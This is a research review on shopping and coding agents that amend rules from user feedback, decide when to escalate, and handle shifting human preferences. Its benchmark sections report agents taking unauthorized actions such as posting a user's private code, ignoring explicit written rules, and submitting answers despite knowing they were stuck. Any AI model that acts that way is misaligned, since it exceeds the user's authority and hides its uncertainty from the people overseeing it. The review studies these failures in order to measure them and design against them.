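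*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that the order of dilemmas affects people's verdicts only on actions they normally accept, and only immediately after a dilemma in which they reject the proposed action. If shopping answers follow this pattern, a user who has just refused a protection plan might judge an ordinary shipping charge differently. The effect is probably smaller for shopping, because most purchases are much easier to judge than moral dilemmas, but an assistant that shows comparison cases could still vary their order.

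### The same question on another day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Thirty people took part in one study and 82 in another, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

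People answered consistently when nearly everyone agreed about a pair. In the larger study, they gave their usual answer to these pairs at least 99% of the time. For controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time across the two studies.

The larger study also asked people to confirm each choice. They went back to the choice instead of confirming it in fewer than 2% of trials, even for controversial pairs. Asking "Are you sure?" therefore misses most of the answers that a person would contradict on another day.

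In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, which suggests that some people were changing how they decided.

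These figures imply that many reversals will occur even if the user's wishes stay the same. Suppose a user gives their settled answer to a hard question 86% of the time. Two independent answers will then differ with probability

2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 24%

If people give their usual answer to an easy question 99% of the time, the chance that their answers differ when asked twice is only 2%. An assistant that rewrote a rule after every reversal would keep changing its rules on hard cases for no good reason.

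Experts' ratings also vary over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, a median of 23 days apart. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the change could be confidently distinguished from ordinary variation. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence of inconsistent ratings than of a general drift. The importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

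Zhang and colleagues also used the repeated idea to check whether an apparent improvement was real. They had used the first ratings to tune a system that selected AI-generated ideas, and its new selections scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. But the unchanged idea's score had risen by more than that, so the improvement disappeared after they subtracted its gain. The corrected estimate is imprecise and leaves room for a modest improvement or decline. Similarly, if a user became more lenient, a shopping assistant could mistake the resulting rise in approvals for proof that its rules had improved.

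### Standards that change through use

Sorting examples can change a person's idea of the category. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this concept evolution. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes a test in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times.

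Random slips could produce that figure if each expert departed from a settled view on about 10% of pages in each session. But slips should change labels in both directions about equally often. For six of the nine experts, significantly more labels changed in one direction than in the other, which suggests that their idea of the category had changed.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort doubtful examples into groups within the main categories. Someone labelling pages about cats might create groups for lions and cat posters, add a note to each, and later move a whole group from "cat" to "not cat". People revised their labels more often with this tool than with a conventional one, yet their labels were more consistent, though consistent labels aren't necessarily correct. An assistant could group purchases where shipping costs more than the item, so that a user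 who changes their mind can update them all at once.

People may also need to see examples before they know their own standards. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to write automatic checks for a language model's output. The model's task was to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Participants graded the model's answers as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that matched their grades.

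Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they worked, a process the researchers call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

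The two participants may have realised that their original criterion was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to suit the model. A user who sees high shipping charges every week could likewise come to accept them because the assistant keeps paying them. One of the two participants twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, which shows that old answers can influence new ones even after the person's opinion has changed. The sessions were short and the researchers didn't ask participants to grade the same outputs again weeks later, so the study can't show which changes lasted.

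A much longer record comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Voters can pick a winner, declare a tie or say both answers are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. This share also rose among votes on the same pair from the same internet address.

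Voters' rankings were steadier. When they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of 2024 as at the start. Chen and colleagues suspect that exposure to better models raised people's standards, but voters may instead have become better at noticing flaws. Voters also wrote their own prompts, so the questions varied, but the increase remained after the researchers accounted for the kind and difficulty of the prompts.

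If shopping preferences behave the same way, "the user prefers free shipping to fast shipping" may stay accurate longer than "five-day delivery is acceptable". The assistant would need to check the second rule more often.

### When an approval becomes a refusal

Suppose the user approves the $46 grinder with $9 shipping, and the assistant records that shipping doesn't count toward the $50 limit. A month later, in a random audit, the user rejects a planned order for a $48 toaster with $9 shipping because $57 is too much.

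One reading is that the refusal is an error, so the original rule should hold. The user might be in a bad mood or have focused on the total because the assistant displayed it more prominently this time. The kidney experiments support this reading, since they show that attentive people often reverse their answers to hard questions within days, but they don't show that the earlier answer is better. If both answers are equally prone to error, the approval is just as likely to be the mistake. The approval deserves more weight only if the user thought about it more carefully or has given other answers that support it.

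The user may instead have learned something, in which case the original rule should change. Perhaps they have seen a month of receipts and realised how much they spend on shipping. The experiments on labelling and grading make this plausible, because people often worked out their standards by applying them. But later answers aren't always wiser. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely more on the factor they considered most important. These participants may have settled on what mattered, or they may have been tired and wanted to simplify the task.

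The difficulty of a case helps to distinguish a real change of mind from ordinary inconsistency. Suppose the user really changes their mind about 5% of cases in a month. Given the earlier figures for ordinary inconsistency, a reversal has about a 14% chance of reflecting a real change on a hard case and about a 72% chance on an easy one. The assistant should therefore take a reversal seriously when a user suddenly refuses something they have always found easy to approve, but it should gather more evidence before changing a rule about a borderline purchase.

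It could use four checks:

| Check | If the refusal was an error | If the user has changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the grinder again | They approve it again | They now refuse it |
| Show the grinder and toaster together | They withdraw the refusal | They withdraw the approval |
| Ask for a reason | The reason applies only to that moment, or they can't give one | The reason also applies to the grinder |
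| Ask whether shipping counts toward the $50 limit | They say no | They say yes |

The checks could also show that both answers were right. If the user needed the grinder urgently but not the toaster, the assistant should distinguish the two cases and keep both decisions.

### How well the checks work

Re-asking old cases is the best-tested way to measure inconsistency, and *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers who collect labels should do it routinely. But one repeat isn't conclusive. If the user's wishes are fixed, each answer has a 14% chance of being wrong, and the first two answers disagree, a third still has a 14% chance of supporting the wrong one.

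Asking people about a varied set of old cases again can reveal a general change in their standards. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly rise in harshness from pairs that didn't include a particular model, then subtracted it from the results for that model. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. An assistant could similarly keep a few old purchases to ask the user about again. If the user now rejects several unrelated ones, they have probably become stricter overall. If their answers change only for purchases with shipping charges, the problem is probably the shipping rule.

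Researchers have also tested what people do when they see that their answers conflict. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 students to make hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their choices were inconsistent, and let them reconsider. The revised choices were more consistent with almost all the standard rules of rational choice they tested.

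In a laboratory experiment described in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60% of participants endorsed all six standard rules. When their choices broke rules they had endorsed, many participants revised the choices to follow the rules. In an earlier version of the paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that most of the violations were mistakes.

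This is good evidence that people will resolve a conflict when given the chance, but weaker evidence that they resolve it correctly, because they may feel pressure to look consistent. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says such methods involve a kind of "education" or "preaching". An assistant should therefore avoid presenting the old rule as the standard. It could show the grinder and toaster side by side and make it equally easy to keep the old answer, keep the new one, or explain why the cases differ.

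Asking people for their reasons can change their answers. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a kidney patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Such questions could help a user think, but an assistant shouldn't assume that a reason given today explains last month's decision. Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting reasons because it is rarely clear from choices alone why someone's preferences changed, but their experiment didn't test whether an AI system could use those reasons to separate real changes from errors.

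Experiments give mixed support for asking the user to confirm the general rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often corrected individual choices to fit a rule they had endorsed, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that earlier cases could influence which rules people endorsed. The assistant could ask about the rule on a different day from the purchase, though neither experiment tested whether this helps.

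These experiments tested the checks separately, on gambles, investments, kidney patients and web pages. They didn't test whether using the checks to decide when to amend an agent's rulebook would bring the rulebook closer to what the user wanted.

### Months of use

Short studies can miss slow changes. If a user's wishes changed on 1% of cases each month, they would change on only 0.5% of cases during a two-week experiment. That would be hard to detect when people reverse their answers to 6% to 20% of repeated questions. After two years, as much as 24% of the user's verdicts could be different.

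Participants in the kidney experiments also never saw what happened to the patients they chose. But a shopper receives the grinder, pays for it and may have to return it. Those experiences could correct mistaken expectations and make the shopper's later answers more reliable, or they could change what the shopper wants. A laboratory study that only repeats hypothetical questions can't measure either effect.

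People who keep returning to an experiment may be unusual too. In the larger kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three valid sessions. If those who stayed were more patient or more interested in the task, a typical user could be less consistent than they were.

The Arena data cover 15 months, but voters only judged answers and didn't set rules for an agent to act on. An agent's actions can change what its user later wants. For instance, a user might get used to a brand because the agent keeps buying it. To measure this effect, researchers would need to follow users and their rulebooks for months, repeat some old questions, and compare users whose agents followed different rules.

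## Tests of whether an agent can tell when to ask

Even a careful user whose wishes don't change can correct the rulebook only on cases the agent escalates, so the loop depends on the agent recognising which cases its rules don't settle.

### Where to set the threshold

A common design uses a confidence threshold. The agent estimates the probability that its decision is right and asks the user if the estimate is too low. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show how to set the threshold. An agent that weighs the expected loss from acting against the cost of a question should ask when its probability of being right is below

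1 − (cost of a question ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose an interruption costs the user $1. The assistant should then ask when it is less than 83% confident if a mistake would waste $6 on shipping, and when it is less than 99.3% confident if a mistake would buy an unwanted $144 protection plan. With the same threshold for both, it would ask too often about shipping or too rarely about protection plans.

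Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 purchases. Its confidence is 99% for 400 of them, 95% for 300, 80% for 200 and 60% for 100, and these estimates are accurate. The total costs below include $1 for each question.

| The assistant asks if it is less than | Questions | Silent errors | Total cost if an error costs $4 | Total cost if an error costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sure | 0 | 99 | $396 | $4,950 |
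| 75% sure | 100 | 59 | $336 | $3,050 |
| 90% sure | 300 | 19 | $376 | $1,250 |
| 98% sure | 600 | 4 | $616 | $800 |

Each increase in the threshold prevents fewer errors per extra question than the one before. Raising it from 75% to 90% adds five questions for every error prevented, and raising it from 90% to 98% adds twenty.

The table assumes that the assistant is calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. Suppose it overstates its confidence by 10 percentage points and uses the 90% threshold. It then decides the 200 purchases in the 80% group by itself, so it asks 100 questions instead of 300, but its silent errors roughly triple, from 19 to 59. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies agents that escalate to other agents and likewise concludes that calibration controls the excess cost, with "confidently wrong" predictions as the main failure.

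### How well models judge their own accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers found a comment toxic. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that kind of case, then had it predict the decision and choose whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini began to act more often than it escalated once the rule's stated accuracy passed 53%. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so only above 91%. Two other models tended to escalate even at the highest accuracies. Swapping one model for another could therefore change how often an agent asks, even if its rulebook stays the same.

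When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models' choices implied that they overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate was 80% overall, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of comment.

Instructions and training helped with part of the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as a question and gave it more time to reason, the share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small model trained to work out the expected losses step by step made almost no mistakes, even on a type of decision it hadn't been trained on. But when it wasn't given a figure for its own accuracy, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to use an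 accuracy estimate but not to produce a good one. The tests didn't include the strongest commercial models, so current agents may do better.

Confidence scores that are too high or too low can still be useful if they rank cases correctly. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system whose scores were off by about 13 percentage points on average but were much better than chance at picking out the decisions to escalate. With a threshold of 0.5, the system made 69% of decisions alone, and only 1 of those 251 was invalid. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced the share it made alone to 44%, though the extra questions could prevent at most one more invalid decision. A shopping assistant whose scores rank cases correctly could use random audits to find the threshold at which its error rate becomes acceptable.

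A low score doesn't always justify a question, because the answer may not change what the agent does. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent compares the value of acting now with the expected value of acting after an answer. Suppose the assistant assigns a 70% chance to its user wanting a burr grinder and a 30% chance to their wanting a blade grinder. The right type is worth $20 to the user and the wrong type is worth nothing. Buying the burr grinder is worth $14 on average, while asking first guarantees $20, so the question is worth $6. If the shop sells only burr grinders and the user would take one anyway, the question is worth nothing, even though the assistant is just as unsure which type the user prefers.

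In the tests, a language model estimated the probabilities and simulated the user's possible answers for four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, choosing a flight and shopping from a vague request. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. The method remains vulnerable to overconfidence, because a model that is 99% sure of the wrong grinder will assign little value to asking. It also counts only the benefit to the current task. An answer that becomes an amendment also helps with later purchases, so an agent in the loop should ask somewhat more often than the method indicates.

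### Predicting a user's permissions

Another approach is to predict the user's answer and ask only when the prediction is uncertain. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants saw requests such as booking a flight and decided whether the assistant could share each piece of data involved. They could choose "always share" or "never share", or they could say yes or no for that occasion and be asked again next time.

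The researchers then combined collaborative filtering with a language model to predict the answers. Collaborative filtering, which is behind many shopping recommendations, finds people who made similar choices in the past and assumes they will keep agreeing. The system gave the most confident of these predictions to the language model, along with the user's own past decisions as examples and some details about their background and attitude to privacy. The language model predicted "allow" or "deny" and gave a confidence level.

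| Predictions counted | Accuracy | Share of requests covered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 100% |
| High confidence only | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Given 1,000 requests, the system could therefore decide all of them with about 149 errors, or decide 259 with about 15 errors and ask the user about the other 741. The 94.4% figure applies only to the 259 requests it decides in the second case.

The system was 66.9% accurate without any of the user's past decisions. Adding decisions from one to four earlier requests raised accuracy by 10.8 points, to 77.7%. Each request could involve several pieces of data, so the user gave more answers than the number of requests suggests. Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 69% were "allow", so always predicting "allow" would have been slightly more accurate than the system was without history.

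The system's accuracy varied widely across users and kinds of data. It predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of users, but only 49% of decisions for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. Accuracy was 100% for fitness goals and 59.1% for payment details, a weakness that a single figure for all requests would hide, even though payment details matter far more to a shopping assistant.

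The test also left out the cases most relevant to escalation. Wu and colleagues scored only "always share" and "never share" decisions, although participants wanted the assistant to ask next time in about 55% of cases. The results therefore show how well the system could tell yes from no when a user was willing to give a standing answer, but not whether it could recognise when the user wanted to decide.

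In *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) reanalysed the data with those cases included. They tried to separate "always share" from every other answer using only a person's background and attitudes. Their best result was about 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent can therefore learn little from a new user's profile about what it may do without asking.

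Cui and colleagues also prove a limit on what such a system can learn from incomplete answers. Part of its possible error comes from differences between the permissions users have decided on and those they haven't, and more answers of the same kind don't remove it. An agent that learns only from escalated cases has the same problem. Cui and colleagues' guarantee requires every kind of permission to have some chance of reaching the user, much as importance weighting does.

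### Following what users say they want

A user could instead describe their preferences in advance. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich (*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, 2025) collected short privacy statements from 307 smartphone users, along with 14,682 decisions about whether apps could use things such as the camera, contacts and location. One participant wrote that they would grant whatever permissions an app requested. GPT-4o then made the same decisions with and without the statements.

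The statements only slightly increased GPT-4o's agreement with individual users, from 66.49% of decisions to 70.42%. The effect varied widely, from a gain of 55 points for one user to a loss of 33 for another. Some of the users with the largest losses had made strong statements that contradicted their own choices.

Closer agreement with users wasn't always safer. The researchers identified six requests that a user had no good reason to grant, because they brought no apparent benefit or had nothing to do with the app's purpose. Participants refused these only 55% of the time, so a model that copied them perfectly would have approved almost half. Adding the privacy statements doubled the share of these decisions in which a second model, Mistral Medium 3, granted a request the user had refused, from 4.38% to 8.77%. Across all requests, however, the statements made both models more cautious,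 so the danger is mainly with permissive users and unnecessary requests.

When GPT-4o and a participant disagreed, the researchers showed the participant the model's reasoning. Participants then sided with the model 49% of the time. They did so in 60% of cases where they had allowed access and the model had refused it, but in 27% of cases where they had refused access and the model had allowed it. Some had probably overlooked something, while others may simply have found the explanation persuasive. An agent that explains its proposed decision before the user answers could therefore improve the answer or distort it.

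Groschupp and colleagues also tried separate confidence thresholds for granting and refusing access. GPT-4o could grant access only if it was 100% confident, but it could refuse at 50%. It then decided 64.3% of cases alone and never granted a request that the user had refused. Its accuracy was only 70.4% because it refused many requests that users had allowed. The researchers measured this on the same data they used to explore thresholds, so the model might grant some requests that new users would refuse. The result shows that a threshold can change the type of error without making the average decision more accurate. For a shopping assistant, needless refusals are usually better than wrongful approvals because the user is likely to notice them.

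This method needs a model whose confidence in a decision rises with how much people agree on it. GPT-4o was more confident when more participants agreed, but GPT-4.1 showed no such relationship and was 97% confident on average.

Past decisions didn't improve agreement here, unlike in Wu and colleagues' study. When GPT-4o received eight of a user's earlier choices in addition to the privacy statement, agreement fell by about one point. The model granted fewer requests that the user had refused, but it refused more that the user had allowed. Wu and colleagues' system also drew on similar users and didn't have to predict "ask me next time" answers, which may explain part of the difference. A few past answers can help an agent, but they don't always.

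### Learning when to ask from approvals

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to interrupt a particular developer. The agent sends the developer's hard constraints, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", to a separate program that enforces them regardless of the language model's output. It adds softer guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code, to the model's instructions when that guidance seems relevant.

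A simple classifier decides about actions that the hard constraints don't settle. It scores each one using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. It adjusts the weight of each feature after every decision the developer makes. The score then determines what happens:

- Above 0.90, Hedwig goes ahead and lists the action in a summary at the end of the session.
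- From 0.20 to 0.90, it goes ahead but marks the action for the developer to inspect afterwards.
- Below 0.20, it stops and asks.

The middle band lets the developer catch an error without being interrupted, but only after the agent has acted. This works better for a code change that the developer can undo than for a payment. Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether an action is reversible.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 changes. They gave Hedwig 20 decisions by an invented cautious developer, and gave Claude Code, the comparison system, that developer's preferences as written instructions. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, labeled 4 of the 11 changes as requiring a question. Hedwig asked about all four, a recall of 1.00, and about two others. Claude Code asked about two of the four, a recall of 0.50, and asked no needless questions. Its instructions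 explicitly told it to raise the two it missed. With an invented permissive developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none.

The difference in recall is only two changes in a single run, so it could easily disappear in a repeat. No real developer took part, and a different judge might have marked different changes. Hedwig also started with a history, while Claude Code had none. The test is a useful example of an agent ignoring a clear written rule, but it can't show that learned thresholds work better.

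Hedwig can also learn the wrong lesson from careless approvals. After a developer approves five changes to one file, Hedwig is less likely to ask about that file again. If the developer approved them out of habit, the classifier learns to skip questions that the developer never considered. Hedwig records how carefully developers review changes, which could help, and it lets them withdraw trust from one type of change without erasing the rest. The test didn't cover this problem because the invented histories contained no careless approvals.

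### Noticing that information is missing

All these systems receive a clearly marked decision, but an agent at work has to notice for itself that it has reached one. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five essential details in each. One database task, for example, asked about "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Agents could ask a simulated person, who supplied a missing detail only when asked about it.

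With complete information, four leading models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When details were missing and the models had to notice and ask for them, they solved 4% to 24%. The drop is so large partly because solving a task required every missing detail. The models also missed most of the gaps. On the programming tasks, their questions covered only 24% to 36% of the missing details, and about 40% to 75% of the questions were irrelevant or repeated.

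The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and went ahead with a confident guess. Claude Opus 4.6 often did notice. In 45% of one group of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A better confidence estimate wouldn't fix that failure, because the agent had already recognized the problem and didn't act on it.

Many gaps also became visible only after the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. A shopping assistant that checks the rulebook once, when the user asks for a kettle, could similarly miss a protection plan offered at checkout.

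Greater general ability won't close all these gaps because, as Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, some requests are ambiguous when the deciding fact exists only in the user's head. A more capable agent can still get better at recognising such requests, and training appears to help. After Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for questions that uncovered a gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about when to ask.

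### Acting beyond what the user authorized

Agents can also overstep when nothing in their software prevents it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks built from 44 real incidents. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and suggests consulting a forum. The agent can find the answer by reading the forum, but it can also post the user's private code there under the user's name. A simulated user is available throughout and would refuse such a step if asked.

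The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something its user hadn't authorized. Across the 24 combinations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both with high reasoning effort and OpenAI's harness. The rate also varied by harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs with two harnesses and 18.9% with the third.

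Overall, the agents overstepped at about the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained malicious instructions (17.6%). They also took an unauthorized action in 19.1% of the runs that completed the user's task.

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and they still overstepped in 14.0% of those, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may not have caused it, since agents may ask more readily in tasks where the boundary is obvious.

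The tasks came from known incidents and put agents under pressure, so 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday use. But the researchers counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed others.

Some violations appear only across several actions, as in the auditor example from Hossain and colleagues. Ten $45 orders in a week would each fall under the shopping assistant's $50 limit, and the assistant could be rightly confident about each one, but its user would object to spending $450. To catch this, the assistant has to check the running total as well as the next purchase.

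## Tests of agents that rewrite their rules after feedback

An agent that asks at the right moment still has to turn the answer into a good amendment to its rules. Researchers can test this step separately by giving an agent a flawed rulebook, correcting the agent's mistakes, and measuring how it handles later cases.

### Repairing a flawed policy

Choi and colleagues built PolicyBank for this purpose. They tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and must follow a company's written policy. Some of the benchmark's official answers contradict its policies. Choi and colleagues kept these contradictions as test material, treating the written policy as the rulebook and the official answers as the intended rule. They found three kinds of gap:

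| Kind of gap | What the policy says | What the company intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance gives a full refund for cancellations due to health or weather. | Those reasons were only examples. |
| Missing exception | Customers can exchange an item only for a different version of the same product. | Customers who receive a broken item can exchange it for an identical one. |
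| False dependency | Customers can get $50 per passenger if they complain about a delay and want to change or cancel the booking. | Eligible customers can get the money even if they keep the booking. |

PolicyBank stores its understanding of the policy as separate entries, each covering one thing the agent can do with a tool, such as cancelling an insured booking. An entry states when it applies, what the agent must check first, who is eligible and what to do. It also records anything the agent has learned that the original policy leaves unclear. The agent looks up the entries it needs during a conversation. After each task, a second model reads the conversation and a developer's feedback, then does one of three things:

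- It adds an entry if the task revealed something that no entry covers.
- It revises an entry that proved wrong or incomplete.
- It changes nothing if there was nothing new to learn.

Ten of the benchmark's tasks involved a gap. For each one, the researchers wrote three variants: one simpler, one with a different customer, product or booking, and one with extra complications. The results below are for the 21 airline variants, with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent.

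| What the agent had to learn from | Average success | Success in all four trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| The correct clarification, written by the researchers | 90% | 87% |

Explanations accounted for most of the difference. An agent told only "fail" has to guess which rule was wrong. A shopping assistant has the same problem when its user rejects an order without giving a reason.

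Explanations closed 82% of the gap in average success between an agent with no memory and one with the correct clarification. They closed only 55% of the gap on the stricter four-trial score. The learned rules often worked on one attempt and failed on another, which matters for an agent that will apply the same rule every week.

Learning these rules didn't noticeably harm the agent's work on the original airline tasks, where average success was 66% without memory and 70% with PolicyBank. But with only pass-or-fail feedback, the four-trial score on those tasks fell from 58% to 52%. The drop could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with the agent sometimes guessing wrong and changing a correct rule.

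Other memory systems did much worse on the airline variants. Two that learn only from successful attempts scored 1% and 2%. A third, ReasoningBank, scored 23%. It also learns from failures, but it stores lessons about whole tasks instead of particular permissions. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the success rate on the variants was 30% without memory and 72% with PolicyBank.

The test made learning easier than it would be in practice. The explanations nearly spelled out the missing rule, for example that the agent should offer compensation whether or not the customer wants to change the booking. The second model's instructions also described gaps much like the ones in the test, including insurance that should cover more reasons than the policy lists. These hints can't explain the whole result if the agent also had them when it received only pass-or-fail feedback and scored 31%.

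Each variant also came immediately after the task it was based on, so the test doesn't show whether an amendment still works after dozens of later amendments. The feedback was always correct, and it came after every task, so the agent never had to decide when to ask for it.

### One rule in three versions

Choi and colleagues follow the insurance rule through two corrections:

1. At first, the agent accepts only health and weather as reasons, so it turns away a customer whose insurance should have covered the cancellation.
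2. After the first correction, PolicyBank widens the rule. The agent now handles the variants correctly, but in a later task it also cancels a booking for a customer who simply chose not to travel and had no right to cancel.
3. After the second correction, PolicyBank narrows the rule to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

The second version overgeneralises from a single correct answer, much like the shopping assistant's broad rule about checkout charges. PolicyBank recovered because the developer was checking every task. An agent that relied on escalation would have had no reason to ask about the wrong cancellation, because its new rule seemed to settle the case, and the customer would probably not have complained.

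It is hard to say whether the third version is right, because the researchers describe the intended rule in two ways. In one, insurance covers legitimate unforeseen circumstances, while in the other, the agent should accept any reason the customer gives. In one variant, a customer cancels because of a "change of plans", which sounds voluntary. A user who explains a rule on two different days could easily be just as inconsistent, leaving the agent with no single rule to converge on.

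### Expert answers with dates

ARIA, a system from ByteDance and the National University of Singapore, comes closer to the full loop because it decides for itself when to ask. In *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it at TikTok Pay, a payment service that must check its customers against watchlists. ARIA compares the details of a customer and a listed person to decide whether they are the same person. A match typically stops the customer from opening an account.

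ARIA makes a provisional decision, then answers a set of questions about it, such as what it has assumed and whether it has enough information about this kind of case. It uses the answers to rate its confidence as high, moderate or low. If the rating is moderate or low and it has expert queries left in its budget, it consults a compliance expert, who may give a verdict, an explanation or a rule.

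Each piece of advice goes into a store with a date and a status. When new advice arrives, a language model compares it with similar older items. If the new advice replaces an old item, ARIA marks the old one as superseded and stops using it. If the two merely conflict, it marks the old one as potentially outdated and gives it less weight. It can also ask the expert to settle a contradiction. To choose which items to use in a new case, ARIA ranks them by

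validity × recency × relevance

where recency shrinks exponentially with the time since an expert last confirmed the item or its status changed. This helps when rules change often, but it has the usual drawback of letting old answers expire: a ban on subscriptions would slip down the ranking simply because the subject hadn't come up for months.

The test used 11,846 real cases in chronological order, of which only 156 were true matches. He and colleagues report the results as rates, which translate into the following numbers of errors when GPT-4o was the underlying model:

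| Questions allowed | Missed matches | False matches | Errors avoided per extra question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 4,046 | |
| 50 | 31 | 3,330 | 15 |
| 100 | 26 | 3,013 | 6 |
| 500 | 21 | 2,560 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 2,308 | 0.5 |
| No limit (ARIA asked 3,121) | 9 | 1,386 | 0.4 |

The first row is for GPT-4o without ARIA. The first 50 questions prevented about 15 errors each, so the answers must have helped with many cases beyond those the experts saw. Beyond 500 questions, each extra one prevented about half an error. An expert's answer can also settle the case that prompted it, so these later gains could come entirely from experts deciding more cases themselves, with no further improvement in the rules.

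The last row is the most relevant to silent errors. ARIA could ask whenever it wasn't highly confident, and it asked roughly one question for every four cases, but it still made about 1,395 errors. If it followed the experts' answers, nearly all of those errors were in cases where it was highly confident, which would put its silent error rate at about 12%. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better, but the result shows that an agent can still make many errors when it can ask as many questions as it wants.

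ARIA improved modestly on simpler methods. With 1,000 questions, a system that asked whenever its confidence was low missed 20 matches and made about 2,510 false ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking about uncertain cases and reusing the answers.

He and colleagues also removed parts of ARIA to test which ones mattered, allowing it 100 questions each time. Without the step that resolves conflicts between old and new advice, ARIA missed 5 more matches and made about 345 more false ones. Limiting the experts to verdicts without explanations did about as much damage, which fits PolicyBank's result on explanations. Ranking advice while ignoring its date made less difference, adding about 96 false matches and no missed ones.

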